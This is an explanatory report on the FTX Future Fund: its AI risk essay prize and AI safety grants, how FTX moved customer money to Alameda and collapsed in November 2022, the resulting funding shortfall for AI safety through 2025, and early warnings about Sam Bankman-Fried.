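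The table does not give Beckstead's overall risk, but it can be estimated from his forecasts. He put the chance of AGI arriving in a given year at about twice as high at the start of the period as at the end of the century. If that chance declines linearly and the total reaches 60 percent by 2100, the chance of AGI is 20 percent by 2043, which matches the table, and about 41 percent by 2070. Multiplying the 41 percent by the 15 percent chance of catastrophe if AGI is developed by 2070 gives an overall risk of roughly 6 percent. An essay that won by moving the 15 percent to 7 percent would have cut the overall risk to about 3 percent, and one that moved it to 35 percent would have raised it to about 14 percent.

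The fund itself would judge whether an essay had changed its views. As a check, a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, would review some of the most popular entries and could identify essays that deserved a prize but had not received one. Beckstead described the superforecasters as a lay jury and acknowledged that they had shown their skill only on shorter-term questions.

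Commenters found other weaknesses. One complained that entrants did not know why Beckstead held his views, so they might attack arguments he did not accept, and the fund might take the unclaimed prize money as evidence that it had been right. Another pointed out that the prize offered nothing for showing that the fund was working on the wrong aspect of AI, or that a different cause deserved the money more. The same commenter thought the cost of solving alignment would be a better target, reasoning that lowering the estimated cost tenfold would raise the value of AI grants as much as lowering the estimated risk from 15 percent to 1.5 percent would reduce it, and that good arguments about cost might be easier to find.

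This last objection seems right, because a funder has to consider how much its money can reduce a risk as well as how large the risk is. Beckstead agreed that the contest had these gaps, but wanted to start with questions that the fund could explain and judge relatively cleanly.

The contest attracted serious work. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page includes Katja Grace's list of counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk and Steven Byrnes's essay on defending the world against out-of-control AGI. In a third essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AI would change the world but would not take it over through superior long-term strategy. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) page lists more entries, including a long one by T. D. Pilditch.

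FTX filed for bankruptcy seven weeks after the announcement, while the contest was still open. Beckstead, who had already resigned, added a note that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes. He urged entrants to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy, his former employer, had decided to run in 2023 so that entrants' effort would not go to waste. That contest had different judges, different rules for winning and less money. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded a total of $225,000 to six essays, which was 15 percent of the Future Fund's top prize.

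### What came of the funded work

The grant for the AI Impacts survey had the clearest result because it paid for a specific piece of work. In the summer of 2022, 738 AI researchers responded. They were only about 17 percent of those contacted, so people worried about AI may have been overrepresented. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and nearly half gave a chance of 10 percent or more. Journalists and campaigners often quoted the second figure in 2023. AI Impacts repeated the survey that year with 2,778 respondents.

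The organizers of the inverse scaling contest also published its 11 winning tasks, and researchers at Google soon tested them on larger models. On six of the tasks, performance fell as models grew but rose again in the largest ones, and only four still showed inverse scaling.

The later work of whole organizations is much harder to credit to the fund. ARC began testing AI models for dangerous abilities and examined OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Its testing team later became METR, now one of the best-known independent evaluators of AI. But Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* page records a November 2022 grant to ARC of $1,250,000, the same amount the Future Fund had given. The effects of the two grants can't be separated, and the matching amounts suggest that ARC would have found the same support elsewhere.

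It is also hard to tell how much FTX's money contributed to the work of the Center for AI Safety. In May 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. That statement probably did more than any other document to bring the subject to politicians' attention. FTX's money may have helped the center grow sooner, but Open Philanthropy had given it $5.16 million in November 2022 and was paying for much of its work by the time of the statement.

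Elicit became a separate company in September 2023 and raised $9 million from investors. It is still in use, so the $5 million helped create a lasting product. Its continued use is weaker evidence for the original safety argument, which depended on AI developers adopting step-by-step supervision for much more powerful systems.

Apart Research may owe more to the Future Fund, because a $95,000 regrant supported its creation as an organization for sharing AI safety research ideas and bringing in new people. It was operating nearly three years after FTX collapsed, but it still depended on donations. In June 2025, a regrantor at Manifund gave it $100,000 to keep going.

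Some of the small career grants went to people who later did important work. Kwa joined METR and was lead author on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which compares AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its measure became one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. The grant of three months' pay in 2022 may have helped Kwa stay in the field, but Kwa was already interested in AI safety and might have found the money elsewhere.

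The Long-Term Future Fund was an obvious alternative to the Future Fund. Commenting on the Future Fund's June update, Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker Linchuan Zhang invited applications from people who wanted to train for AI safety work, and said his fund was better equipped to assess them than many individual regrantors. According to EA Funds' *April 2023* grant report (2023), about 45 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. A student who did not get FTX money could therefore have received a similar grant, funded in large part by Moskovitz and Tuna.

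## The collapse of FTX in November 2022 and the state of the grants

Every grant the Future Fund promised depended on FTX and Alameda having funds to give away. By the summer of 2022, much of the money the two companies were spending belonged to FTX's customers.

### How customers' money reached Alameda

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Bankman-Fried a month after the collapse. According to its *Complaint* (2022), customers' money had been going to Alameda since FTX opened in May 2019, partly through bank transfers and partly through Alameda's trading account.

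Until at least 2021, many FTX customers deposited dollars by sending them to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX credited the customers as if it held the money, while Alameda mixed the dollars with its own and spent them. Some accounts were in the name of North Dimension, an Alameda subsidiary whose website, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, posed as an online shop for laptops and phones. FTX recorded the debt in an internal account called "fiat@ftx.com", which did not mention Alameda. By 2022, Alameda's part of that debt was more than $8 billion. When staff moved it to another account, FTX's software began charging Alameda interest, so Bankman-Fried had them move it again, to the account of a person with no apparent connection to Alameda.

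Alameda's trading account worked like an unlimited overdraft. Ordinary customers who borrowed on FTX had to leave collateral, meaning assets that FTX could sell if they didn't repay. FTX told regulators that its software checked each customer's collateral every 30 seconds and sold assets if the collateral was too low. In 2019 and 2020, Bankman-Fried ordered code changes that let Alameda's balance fall below zero without collateral and exempted it from the automatic sales. No other customer had these privileges. Whatever Alameda drew from the account came from other customers' deposits.

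In May 2022, cryptocurrency prices crashed and Alameda's outside lenders demanded repayment. Alameda could not pay them all, so it used this overdraft to take billions of dollars from FTX. Over the summer it took hundreds of millions more for investments and for loans to Bankman-Fried and other executives.

The Future Fund was making many of its grants in the same months, and some of the money came from the same accounts. FTX's new managers later found that the FTX Foundation had funded grants from accounts that mixed customers' and companies' money. On 19 May 2022, for example, North Dimension sent $300,000 directly to someone writing a book about how to work out what humans value.

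### Why FTT could not pay the customers back

A large part of Alameda's assets was FTX's own token, FTT. In a separate complaint against Ellison and Wang, the SEC alleged that FTX gave Alameda its FTT for free, and that Ellison then used automated purchases to raise the token's price so that Alameda could borrow more against it.

As a simplified example, suppose an exchange owes its customers $10 billion. It keeps $2 billion in cash and lends $8 billion to a sister firm, which spends the money on investments it cannot sell quickly. The firm pledges as collateral 400 million tokens that the exchange created and gave it. The few tokens that outsiders trade sell for $25 each, so the collateral is worth $10 billion on paper and the loan looks safe. Customers then withdraw $2 billion, the exchange runs out of cash, and the token's price falls to $5.

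| | Before the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $2 billion | $0 |
| Loan, valued at what the exchange could recover from the tokens | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Owed to customers | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Shortfall | none | $6 billion |

Even $2 billion is too optimistic, because it assumes somebody would buy all 400 million tokens at $5. The token's main use is to get discounts at an exchange that has just stopped paying its customers. If nobody wants it, the shortfall is the full $8 billion. The exchange could create more tokens, but they would raise no money unless outsiders bought them. Bitcoin would have been much better collateral, because many people would still want it after the exchange failed.

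CoinDesk's *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Blur* described a private Alameda balance sheet for 30 June 2022 with $14.6 billion in assets. The two main FTT entries came to $5.8 billion, or 40 percent of the total. That was more than the value of all the FTT in circulation, which FTX's website put at about $5.1 billion. Alameda had $134 million in cash and similar assets and $8 billion in liabilities.

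That balance sheet probably understated the problem. It listed $7.4 billion in loans, which was less than Alameda owed FTX for the customers' bank deposits alone. The SEC alleged that Bankman-Fried had told Alameda to hide its overdraft from lenders. CoinDesk also cautioned that the document might cover only part of Alameda.

In November 2022 FTX could not return deposits that it had promised to keep available. Bankman-Fried still maintains that FTX was solvent and only temporarily short of cash, and some of Alameda's investments did later become very valuable, especially its shares in Anthropic. But FTX's customers had never agreed to put their money into startups. In 2026 an appeals court upheld his fraud conviction and 25-year sentence, and ruled that later gains had no bearing on whether he had committed fraud (White, *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*).

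### From 2 to 11 November

CoinDesk published its report on Wednesday, 2 November. On Sunday, 6 November, the chief executive of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. It held more than $500 million worth, which it had received when Bankman-Fried bought back its early stake in FTX. To support the price, Ellison publicly offered to buy all of Binance's FTT at $22 a token, although Alameda's June balance sheet had shown only about a quarter of the necessary cash.

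The announcement frightened FTX's customers, and many began withdrawing their money. On 7 November Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that FTX was fine and had enough to cover all its clients' holdings. He later deleted the message.

FTX stopped withdrawals on 8 November, and FTT lost about 80 percent of its value. Binance said the same day that it had signed a non-binding agreement to buy FTX, subject to an inspection of the company. Binance abandoned the deal on 9 November, citing the inspection and reports that FTX had mishandled customers' funds. The SEC dates about $5 billion of withdrawals to 9 November, but FTX had already stopped most payments by then, so most of that money probably left earlier.

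Bankman-Fried was meanwhile looking for other investors to cover the shortfall. The balance sheet he sent them had an entry of minus $8 billion, which he described as a "hidden, poorly internally labeled 'fiat@ account'". Ellison told Alameda employees on 9 November that she, Bankman-Fried, Wang and Singh had known that Alameda was using customers' money.

On 10 November Bankman-Fried apologized on Twitter and said Alameda was winding down trading, but still claimed FTX International's assets were worth more than its clients' deposits. The Future Fund's staff resigned that day. On 11 November Bankman-Fried resigned too, and FTX and about 100 related companies filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 of US law, which protects a company from its creditors while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. Lawyers count several important legal periods from the day of filing, which they call the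 petition date.

The bankrupt companies, under new management, became known as the FTX estate. The estate later calculated that the exchange had owed customers $8.7 billion when it filed for bankruptcy. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, more than $6.4 billion of this was ordinary currency and stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a fixed value) that FTX had misappropriated. The judge at Bankman-Fried's trial put customers' losses at about $8 billion, investors' at $1.7 billion and lenders' at $1.3 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026).

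### The resignation letter

Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Balwit, Ramakrishnan and MacAskill announced their resignation in a short public letter, *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* (Beckstead, 2022). Some news reports date the letter to 11 November, probably because of the time difference. The team wrote that there were likely to be "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", but did not say how many or how much money was involved.

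The Future Fund team also had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that had paid for the fund. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported that they condemned any deception or dishonesty by FTX's leaders without claiming to know what had happened. They said they were looking for ways to help grantees personally.

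The letter was bad news even for people who had already received their grants. If the money had come from fraud, they had to consider whether it was right to keep it and whether the estate might demand it back for FTX's creditors, which is called a clawback.

The fund could not pay its remaining grants because it apparently had no endowment (money set aside permanently for giving). FTX and Alameda supplied cash as the fund needed it. An endowment would have kept payments going for a while after the companies failed, but it would not have solved the underlying problem if Bankman-Fried had funded it with customers' deposits.

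### Where the collapse left grantees

Grantees who were still waiting for their money had the most immediate problem. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting a $158,000 grant to cover fees and living costs. Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that none of it had arrived by November. Kettnaker's college set a deadline of 31 January to find other funding. Other donors offered emergency grants that winter, but Kettnaker found no replacement and left on 1 February.

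Grantees who had been paid but had not yet spent the money faced a harder decision. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit, had received $350,000 in August for work on pandemics and access to vaccines. It told Bloomberg News that it had not spent the money and had no immediate plans to (*Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*). Waiting delayed the work, but spending the money could leave the charity unable to repay it. Returning money voluntarily was also difficult. Howcroft spoke to an American grantee who was still trying to give back more than $150,000 five months after the collapse. Mark Felger, a lawyer whom about a dozen grantees had contacted, said many planned to wait and see.

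1Day Sooner had already spent an earlier grant of $25,000, which came directly from North Dimension. A grantee that had spent its money could repay the estate only from other income or savings. For individuals, this could mean returning several months' wages that they had already worked for and paid tax on. Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite*, written by a blogger who had received $33,000, argued that people should give up unspent FTX money if they could do so without great hardship, but did not have to give up what they had already earned or spent. This is a reasonable moral distinction, but it does not determine what a bankruptcy court might order.

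Many grantees had more than one of these problems, because donors often pay large grants in installments. ProPublica received the first part of its $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation in February 2022. According to Kahn, the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold within days of the collapse. ProPublica therefore had to replace future income while worrying about the money it already had. Future Fund grantees with multi-year grants could face both problems too.

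Some people received FTX money through another organization. For example, the Future Fund had awarded Longview $15 million to give to others. Small projects also often use a fiscal sponsor, a charity that legally receives and holds money for a project with no charitable status of its own. A researcher might therefore have no contract with FTX and might not know that it had paid for her work. If the estate demanded repayment, the charity in the middle might have to use its other funds or ask the researcher for money she had already spent. If FTX had not yet paid the charity, the researcher might lose her grant.

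Universities often played a similar role for academics. Howcroft calculated from the fund's announcements that projects linked to universities had received more than $13 million, but the announced money had not necessarily arrived. In Kettnaker's case, there was a large gap between the amount announced and the amount received.

### How much the fund never paid

The Future Fund had committed $160 million in grants by 1 September 2022, according to its own total, which Kahn cited as the amount it had awarded. That total included grants that recipients had already received and spent, so it does not measure what grantees lost. People often repeat it as the amount lost, however, and Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, for example, describes about $160 million in committed grants as "not disbursed".

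An unnamed person familiar with the fund told Bloomberg News that roughly $90 million in promised grants would never be paid. This is the best estimate of the loss.

The estimate that $90 million was unpaid comes from one anonymous source, which is weak evidence, but it fits the other figures fairly well. In October 2022 the FTX Foundation said it had given away $90 million through the Future Fund, a separate figure that appears to match the estimate by coincidence. If all of that had reached grantees, about $70 million of the September total was still unpaid. The unpaid total would reach $90 million if the fund promised another $20 million between September and November, which seems plausible because it had added $28 million over the summer.

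This estimate of the unpaid money could be too low or too high. The foundation's figure for money given away may have included future installments, in which case the fund had paid out less and owed more. But the fund's public lists also included at least one grant that the recipient had declined. MITRE, a research organization, turned down $485,000 and asked the fund to remove the grant from its website. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5 million. If the fund's total included these grants, part of the unpaid money would never have been paid.

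Some estimates put the Future Fund's promises at $190 million, adding about $30 million in regrants to the fund's June total of $160 million. That total already included regrants, so these estimates probably count them twice. On the more likely figures, the fund failed to pay roughly half of what it had promised.

No public source gives the unpaid amount for AI safety alone. AI had received about a fifth of the fund's commitments by September, and the same share of $90 million would be $18 million. The actual amount may be lower, because many of the AI grants were small and covered only a few months' work, and the fund may well have paid those in full at the start.

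## The funding shock to AI safety, November 2022 to 2023

The Future Fund probably left at most about $18 million in promised AI safety grants unpaid, a sum that other donors could have covered. But its grantees all sought new funding in the same few weeks, and Open Philanthropy, the obvious funder to ask, had lost almost half its assets during 2022. As a result, people who had never dealt with FTX soon found it harder to get grants too.

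### How the loss spread

Grantees who were still waiting for payment felt the loss first. Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge doctoral student, needed about £27,000 a year for fees and £18,000 to live on, according to Howcroft. The promised $158,000 would have covered almost three years of his course, which he expected to last four. He had counted on the money arriving before his first end-of-term bill. When he left in February 2023, he asked for his place to be held for the rest of the academic year.

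It is unclear how many students had FTX money. One grantee told Howcroft that hundreds had between $10,000 and $50,000 each, a guess based on numbers in online groups. That looks high, since the fund had made only 119 grants below $50,000 by the end of June, but the guess may include students whom other organizations paid with FTX money.

Grantees then held back money they had already received, out of caution. 1Day Sooner, for example, had $350,000 unspent. Other funders' grantees also faced delays. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, had received FTX money. It also handled payments for EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund. In December 2022 EA Funds was still paying grants, but more slowly than usual. High Impact Engineers, whose grant was approved in September, was still waiting for its money. One city's effective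 altruism group paused hiring for a post because of funding and hoped to resume in the new year.

Some of the losses fell on services that other organizations relied on. *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency* is about one such service, which gave technical help to groups in the movement. A former client said the agency had quickly fixed problems that would otherwise have taken hours.

Applications to the remaining funders also rose, but unevenly. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund that pays for movement-building, received 595 applications in 2022 and 280 in 2023 up to 5 June, an annual rate of about 650, or a tenth more. The average request fell from about $131,000 to $61,000, perhaps because applicants no longer expected grants on FTX's scale.

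Newer funders had far more applicants than they could support. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) cites about 600 applications to Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone ran partly with Tallinn's money, and about 500 to the Nonlinear Network, which let people apply to several AI safety funders at once. Lightspeed had committed $5 million, or roughly $8,000 per applicant.

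### Emergency grants

Nonlinear offered the quickest and smallest help. Two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022) offered Future Fund grantees up to $10,000 each to tide them over. The application form took less than ten minutes to complete. Nonlinear had a small budget, and when it closed applications it referred people to Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

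Open Philanthropy invited FTX grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or the growth of the longtermist community to apply for funding. They could apply if FTX had not paid them in full, or if they had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. People expecting a regrant from an organization that had lost its FTX money could apply too.

Open Philanthropy planned to judge applications by its usual standard, with some allowance for the benefits of stability. It didn't promise to replace anyone's grant, and warned that it might reject a sizable fraction of applications. It aimed to answer within six weeks, or sooner if the request was urgent and the work looked strong. Donors who might give more than $250,000 could ask to join the effort. Open Philanthropy later extended this offer to anyone giving six figures. These donors could contribute to its program or ask to see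 particular kinds of applications and fund them directly.

One commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy guarantee grantees against clawbacks so that they could spend their money without fear. Its staff did not expect to do so. Another commenter said such a guarantee might backfire, because hardly anyone would bother to sue a philosophy student with no savings unless a rich foundation was backing her.

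The only published total for the program is the $753,162 that Open Philanthropy recommended to support career transitions for individual Future Fund grantees. That would be enough for about 30 people at $25,000 each. The total excludes the program's emergency grants to organizations, which Open Philanthropy recorded separately.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already had a way to make grants quickly. According to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, it had chosen about 20 volunteers in 2022 and given them a combined $4 million for fast grants. Each volunteer's budget grows or shrinks depending on how highly the fund's assessors value that volunteer's grants in a later round.

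After FTX failed, Tallinn doubled these budgets. A commenter on *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets* understood that the budget for the main round was not rising, in which case the fund was mostly bringing forward money it would have given later. The earlier money could still save an organization about to miss payroll. The combined budget later reached about $10 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. But recipients had to be charities or have a charity as fiscal sponsor, which made the program a poor fit for most individuals.

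### Open Philanthropy's higher bar

In Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX related events*, co-chief executive Holden Karnofsky announced that the organization was pausing most new longtermist commitments, including those on AI. It would keep its existing promises and still make some urgent grants, especially small ones. It would also pay whatever its core grantees needed to avoid harmful disruption. In December 2022, for example, it recommended two grants totaling $11.4 million to Effective Ventures, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation*.

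The pause ended around the turn of the year, once Karnofsky had set a new standard for grants. He described the method in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023). His team ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-related funders. They divided the list into tiers, calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier, and compared it with a budget that would use up the available capital in 20 to 50 years.

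Choosing 20 years instead of 50 raised annual spending by less than half. If investments earn 5 percent a year after inflation, spending about 8 percent of the initial capital each year uses it up in 20 years, and spending 5.5 percent makes it last 50.

Karnofsky decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. Tier 5 grants qualified only under conditions such as taking little time to investigate, and Open Philanthropy was reluctant to imply that it would keep renewing them. About 40 percent of the longtermist grant money Open Philanthropy had given in the previous 18 months would have met the tier 4 standard, and about 70 percent would have reached tier 5. He estimated that roughly 55 percent would have qualified overall.

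The shock also reached organizations that had never taken FTX money, because Open Philanthropy could drop one of its weaker grantees to fund a former FTX grantee that ranked higher. Karnofsky expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because many good projects now had no other funder. He also expected more discontinued grants than usual, but said Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organizations time to plan.

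FTX's collapse was only one reason Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen sharply, and more people were seeking longtermist grants. Open Philanthropy also roughly doubled the standard for its global health grants, which had little to do with FTX. It would probably have become more selective about AI safety in 2023 even if the Future Fund had survived.

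Applicants could not easily tell whether they met the standard, because it referred to particular past grants and Karnofsky did not publish the ranking. A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, wrote that uncertainty about future funding made the group more hesitant to launch longtermist organizations. Staff at Lightcone and the research group Rethink Priorities offered to have their own tiers published. Others objected that readers would treat a rating of one grant as a judgment of the whole organization. Both sides had a point, but keeping the ranking secret was harder on newcomers, who had no past grant to compare themselves with and often no contact at Open Philanthropy to ask.

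### Established organizations

The Alignment Research Center lost very little, because in November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave it a grant that matched the Future Fund's, so it could give up all its FTX money. Longterm Wiki's *Funding from FTX* summarizes the statement the center published about the money.

The Center for AI Safety had more at stake, having received $6.5 million from FTX. Open Philanthropy granted it $5.16 million that November, which would not quite have covered repaying the FTX money, let alone a year of operating costs. But the center kept working, and it released its statement on extinction risk six months later.

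Ought found money outside philanthropy when investors put $9 million into Elicit, nearly twice what the Future Fund had given Ought. Few AI safety groups could do the same, because most had nothing to sell. Lightcone had a harder time than any of these three. It cut its budget and later faced a lawsuit from the FTX estate.

All of them had a record that a funder could check, and most already had other donors. Alexander Berger, who became Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive in 2023, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that Open Philanthropy had helped some of the organizations that FTX had let down, and that the search for affected grantees had led to strong opportunities across its work on catastrophic risks. A well-run organization that lost FTX's support could end up with a closer relationship with a more reliable donor.

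### Newcomers and independent researchers

Individuals lost a way of finding money as well as the money. A student could get a Future Fund grant because a regrantor knew her work, but the regrantors lost their budgets when the fund closed. Manifund and Lightspeed restored part of this system in 2023, but with far less money. *Observations* counts five new grantmakers that year, four of which had together committed $8.5–9.7 million across all causes. Some of that came from Tallinn, who would probably have given it away anyway.

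The Long-Term Future Fund was the natural place for these people to apply. Stephen McAleese calculated in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023, updated in 2025) that its median AI safety grant was $25,000, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. In September 2023 the fund was $450,000 a month short for the next six months, equal to 18 grants of that size each month. The shortfall was about 80% of the fund's average monthly grants in 2023, when it gave away $6.67 million, or about $556,000 a month.

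Besides FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy's decision to stop funding the Long-Term Future Fund directly, and instead match up to $3.5 million in other people's donations, contributed to the funding shock. Both organizations wanted more independence from each other, which was sensible after FTX, but the change came when small grantees had few alternatives.

In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that grantmakers had complained for years of too few good projects, but in the past month or two had begun to complain of too little money. He based this mostly on word of mouth, but the Long-Term Future Fund's shortfall and the number of applications to Lightspeed are consistent with his account.

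Grantmakers were also in short supply. Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff who handled them had only doubled. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, and the organization could not assess every plausible application. A newcomer might therefore go without a grant even though Open Philanthropy had the money and would have liked the project. The Future Fund's regrantors had done much of this assessment for small grants.

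Training programs were also short of experienced people. In the summer of 2023, SERI MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, had 460 applicants and accepted about 60. The program cost less than $1 million, so McAleese doubted that money was the obstacle and guessed that the program lacked suitable mentors. Many of the rejected applicants would have struggled to enter the field even if FTX had stayed solvent.

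### How far funding fell

Estimates of total AI safety funding use different methods, so the figures below are better for judging the size of the changes than for establishing exact amounts.

| Year | AI safety funding | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | less than about $125 million | Long-Term Future Fund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Open Philanthropy's giving outside GiveWell's charities | Includes other causes, so the true figure was lower |
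| 2022 | about $115 million | The 2023 figure, adjusted for a projected fall of 30 percent | Combines an early projection with a later count |
| 2023 | about $80 million | McAleese's figures for three main funders | Omits governments, companies and smaller donors |
| 2024 | $111 million | McAleese's count of all the main sources | Some entries are estimates |
| 2025 | about $550 million | Manifund's figures for eight funders | Counts some money twice and defines AI safety differently |

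The figure for 2021 is only an upper bound. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* gives totals that leave about $100 million for everything Open Philanthropy funded outside GiveWell's charities. The other two funders gave less than $25 million between them, again including other causes.

McAleese estimated that AI safety grants in 2023 included $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, based mainly on their published grants. These figures depend on when a funder records a multi-year grant. They also exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. McAleese estimated this at $32 million a year for four companies, based on the number of safety staff, their average pay and an allowance for other costs.

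In July 2023, McAleese projected that the main funders connected to effective altruism would give 30 percent less than in 2022. If $80 million represents a 30 percent drop, the 2022 total was about $115 million. The Future Fund had committed about $32 million to AI by August 2022, or 28 percent of that total. The projected drop is therefore about what one would expect if the Future Fund disappeared and everyone else kept giving the same amount.

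Two things suggest that the drop was smaller. *Observations* says that the projection underestimated Open Philanthropy's giving, though it agrees that the main funders would probably give less in 2023. The 2022 total also includes money that FTX promised but never paid. If $18 million of the AI money never arrived, recipients got about $97 million in 2022, and the fall to 2023 was about 17 percent.

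### Did the collapse cripple AI safety?

A fall of 17 to 30 percent hurt the field but did not cripple it. The main organizations survived, and some of their best-known work appeared within months. Funders also had some freedom to cut the least promising projects first. Berger admitted that FTX's commitments had made money look abundant and lowered Open Philanthropy's standards. Open Philanthropy had helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, under those lower standards, and would not have done so under its new ones.

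The damage looks much worse when measured against expectations. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. In hindsight, Berger called that forecast very wrong. The fund's collapse cut expected future funding for such work by more than half. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that halving the money in a field makes each further dollar about twice as valuable, because it expects funders to pay for the best projects first. By that rule, its own grants had become more than twice as valuable.

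The number of projects was also growing. Berger estimated that the supply of grants good enough for Open Philanthropy to make had been rising by about 50 percent a year across its work on catastrophic risks, though the growth might have been slowing. If AI safety grew at that rate while its funding fell by 30 percent, the money available per good project would have dropped by more than half in a year. This is probably why applicants found funding so scarce in 2023 even though the large organizations survived.

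### How soon other donors replaced the money

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and public interest in AI rose very fast. However, new donors do not seem to have filled the gap quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave much more, about $21 million across all causes by the middle of 2023, compared with about $18 million in all of 2022. But according to Berger, Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks barely grew in 2023, and in March 2024 he still saw little other philanthropic money going to work on the dangers of advanced AI.

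Governments and companies did announce large sums. The British government promised £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $10 million on AI safety research in each of 2023 and 2024, with $5 million of the total coming from Open Philanthropy. In October 2023 a group of AI companies announced a $10 million fund, mainly for testing models. Little of this could help an independent researcher who had lost an FTX grant the previous winter. OpenAI announced a $10 million program open to graduate students and individuals, but not until December 2023, ten months after Kettnaker left Cambridge.

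By 2024 the total was back to roughly its 2022 level. The three funders in the 2023 count gave about $81 million, almost the same as the year before. Other sources gave another $30 million, including about $10 million each from OpenAI and the National Science Foundation. That $30 million is close to what the Future Fund had committed in 2022, so replacing the money took about two years, and much of the new money went to different people.

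The large increase in funding came later. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. That estimate covers public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which also supports work on other catastrophic risks. It isn't directly comparable with McAleese's figure of $64 million for 2024, but the growth was clearly very large. Manifund's estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, though much of that depends on funders' plans.

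Established organizations benefited most visibly. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among the research group's main supporters. The commitments FAR.AI received for 2025 alone nearly matched all the Future Fund had promised to AI.

Other areas that the Future Fund had supported did less well. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants that year went to AI. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) found that Open Philanthropy's giving to other catastrophic risks had stayed about level, but a commenter pointed out that several of the best-known organizations were shrinking, including ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global disaster.

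## What was known about Bankman-Fried, and what the inquiries found

No public evidence shows that anyone in effective altruism, apart from Bankman-Fried and three colleagues, knew he was taking customers' money. But several of the movement's leaders had heard former colleagues call him dishonest years before helping him give money away. The dispute over blame is mostly about how those leaders should have responded to these complaints.

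### The 2018 split at Alameda

Bankman-Fried started Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to donate half the profits. Two donors from the movement provided the initial funding. Luke Ding invested $6 million, and Tallinn lent ether worth $110 million.

TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023) reported that the firm was soon in trouble. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, said staff had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. Executives believed Bankman-Fried had agreed to keep 40 percent of the company and had then registered himself as its sole owner. Three former employees said he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

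In early April 2018, four executives asked Bankman-Fried to resign in return for a buyout and threatened to leave if he refused. He refused the next day, and they left along with about half of the 30 employees. Their planning document for the meeting accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They also wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain".

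*Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, by a former employee who quit in the same period, gives a less negative view of him. It describes a bad manager who never prepared for meetings and a firm that would have earned more by holding bitcoin. But Bankman-Fried let the author warn job candidates against joining, and paid the author in cash for a stake in the company that they had discussed but never put in a contract.

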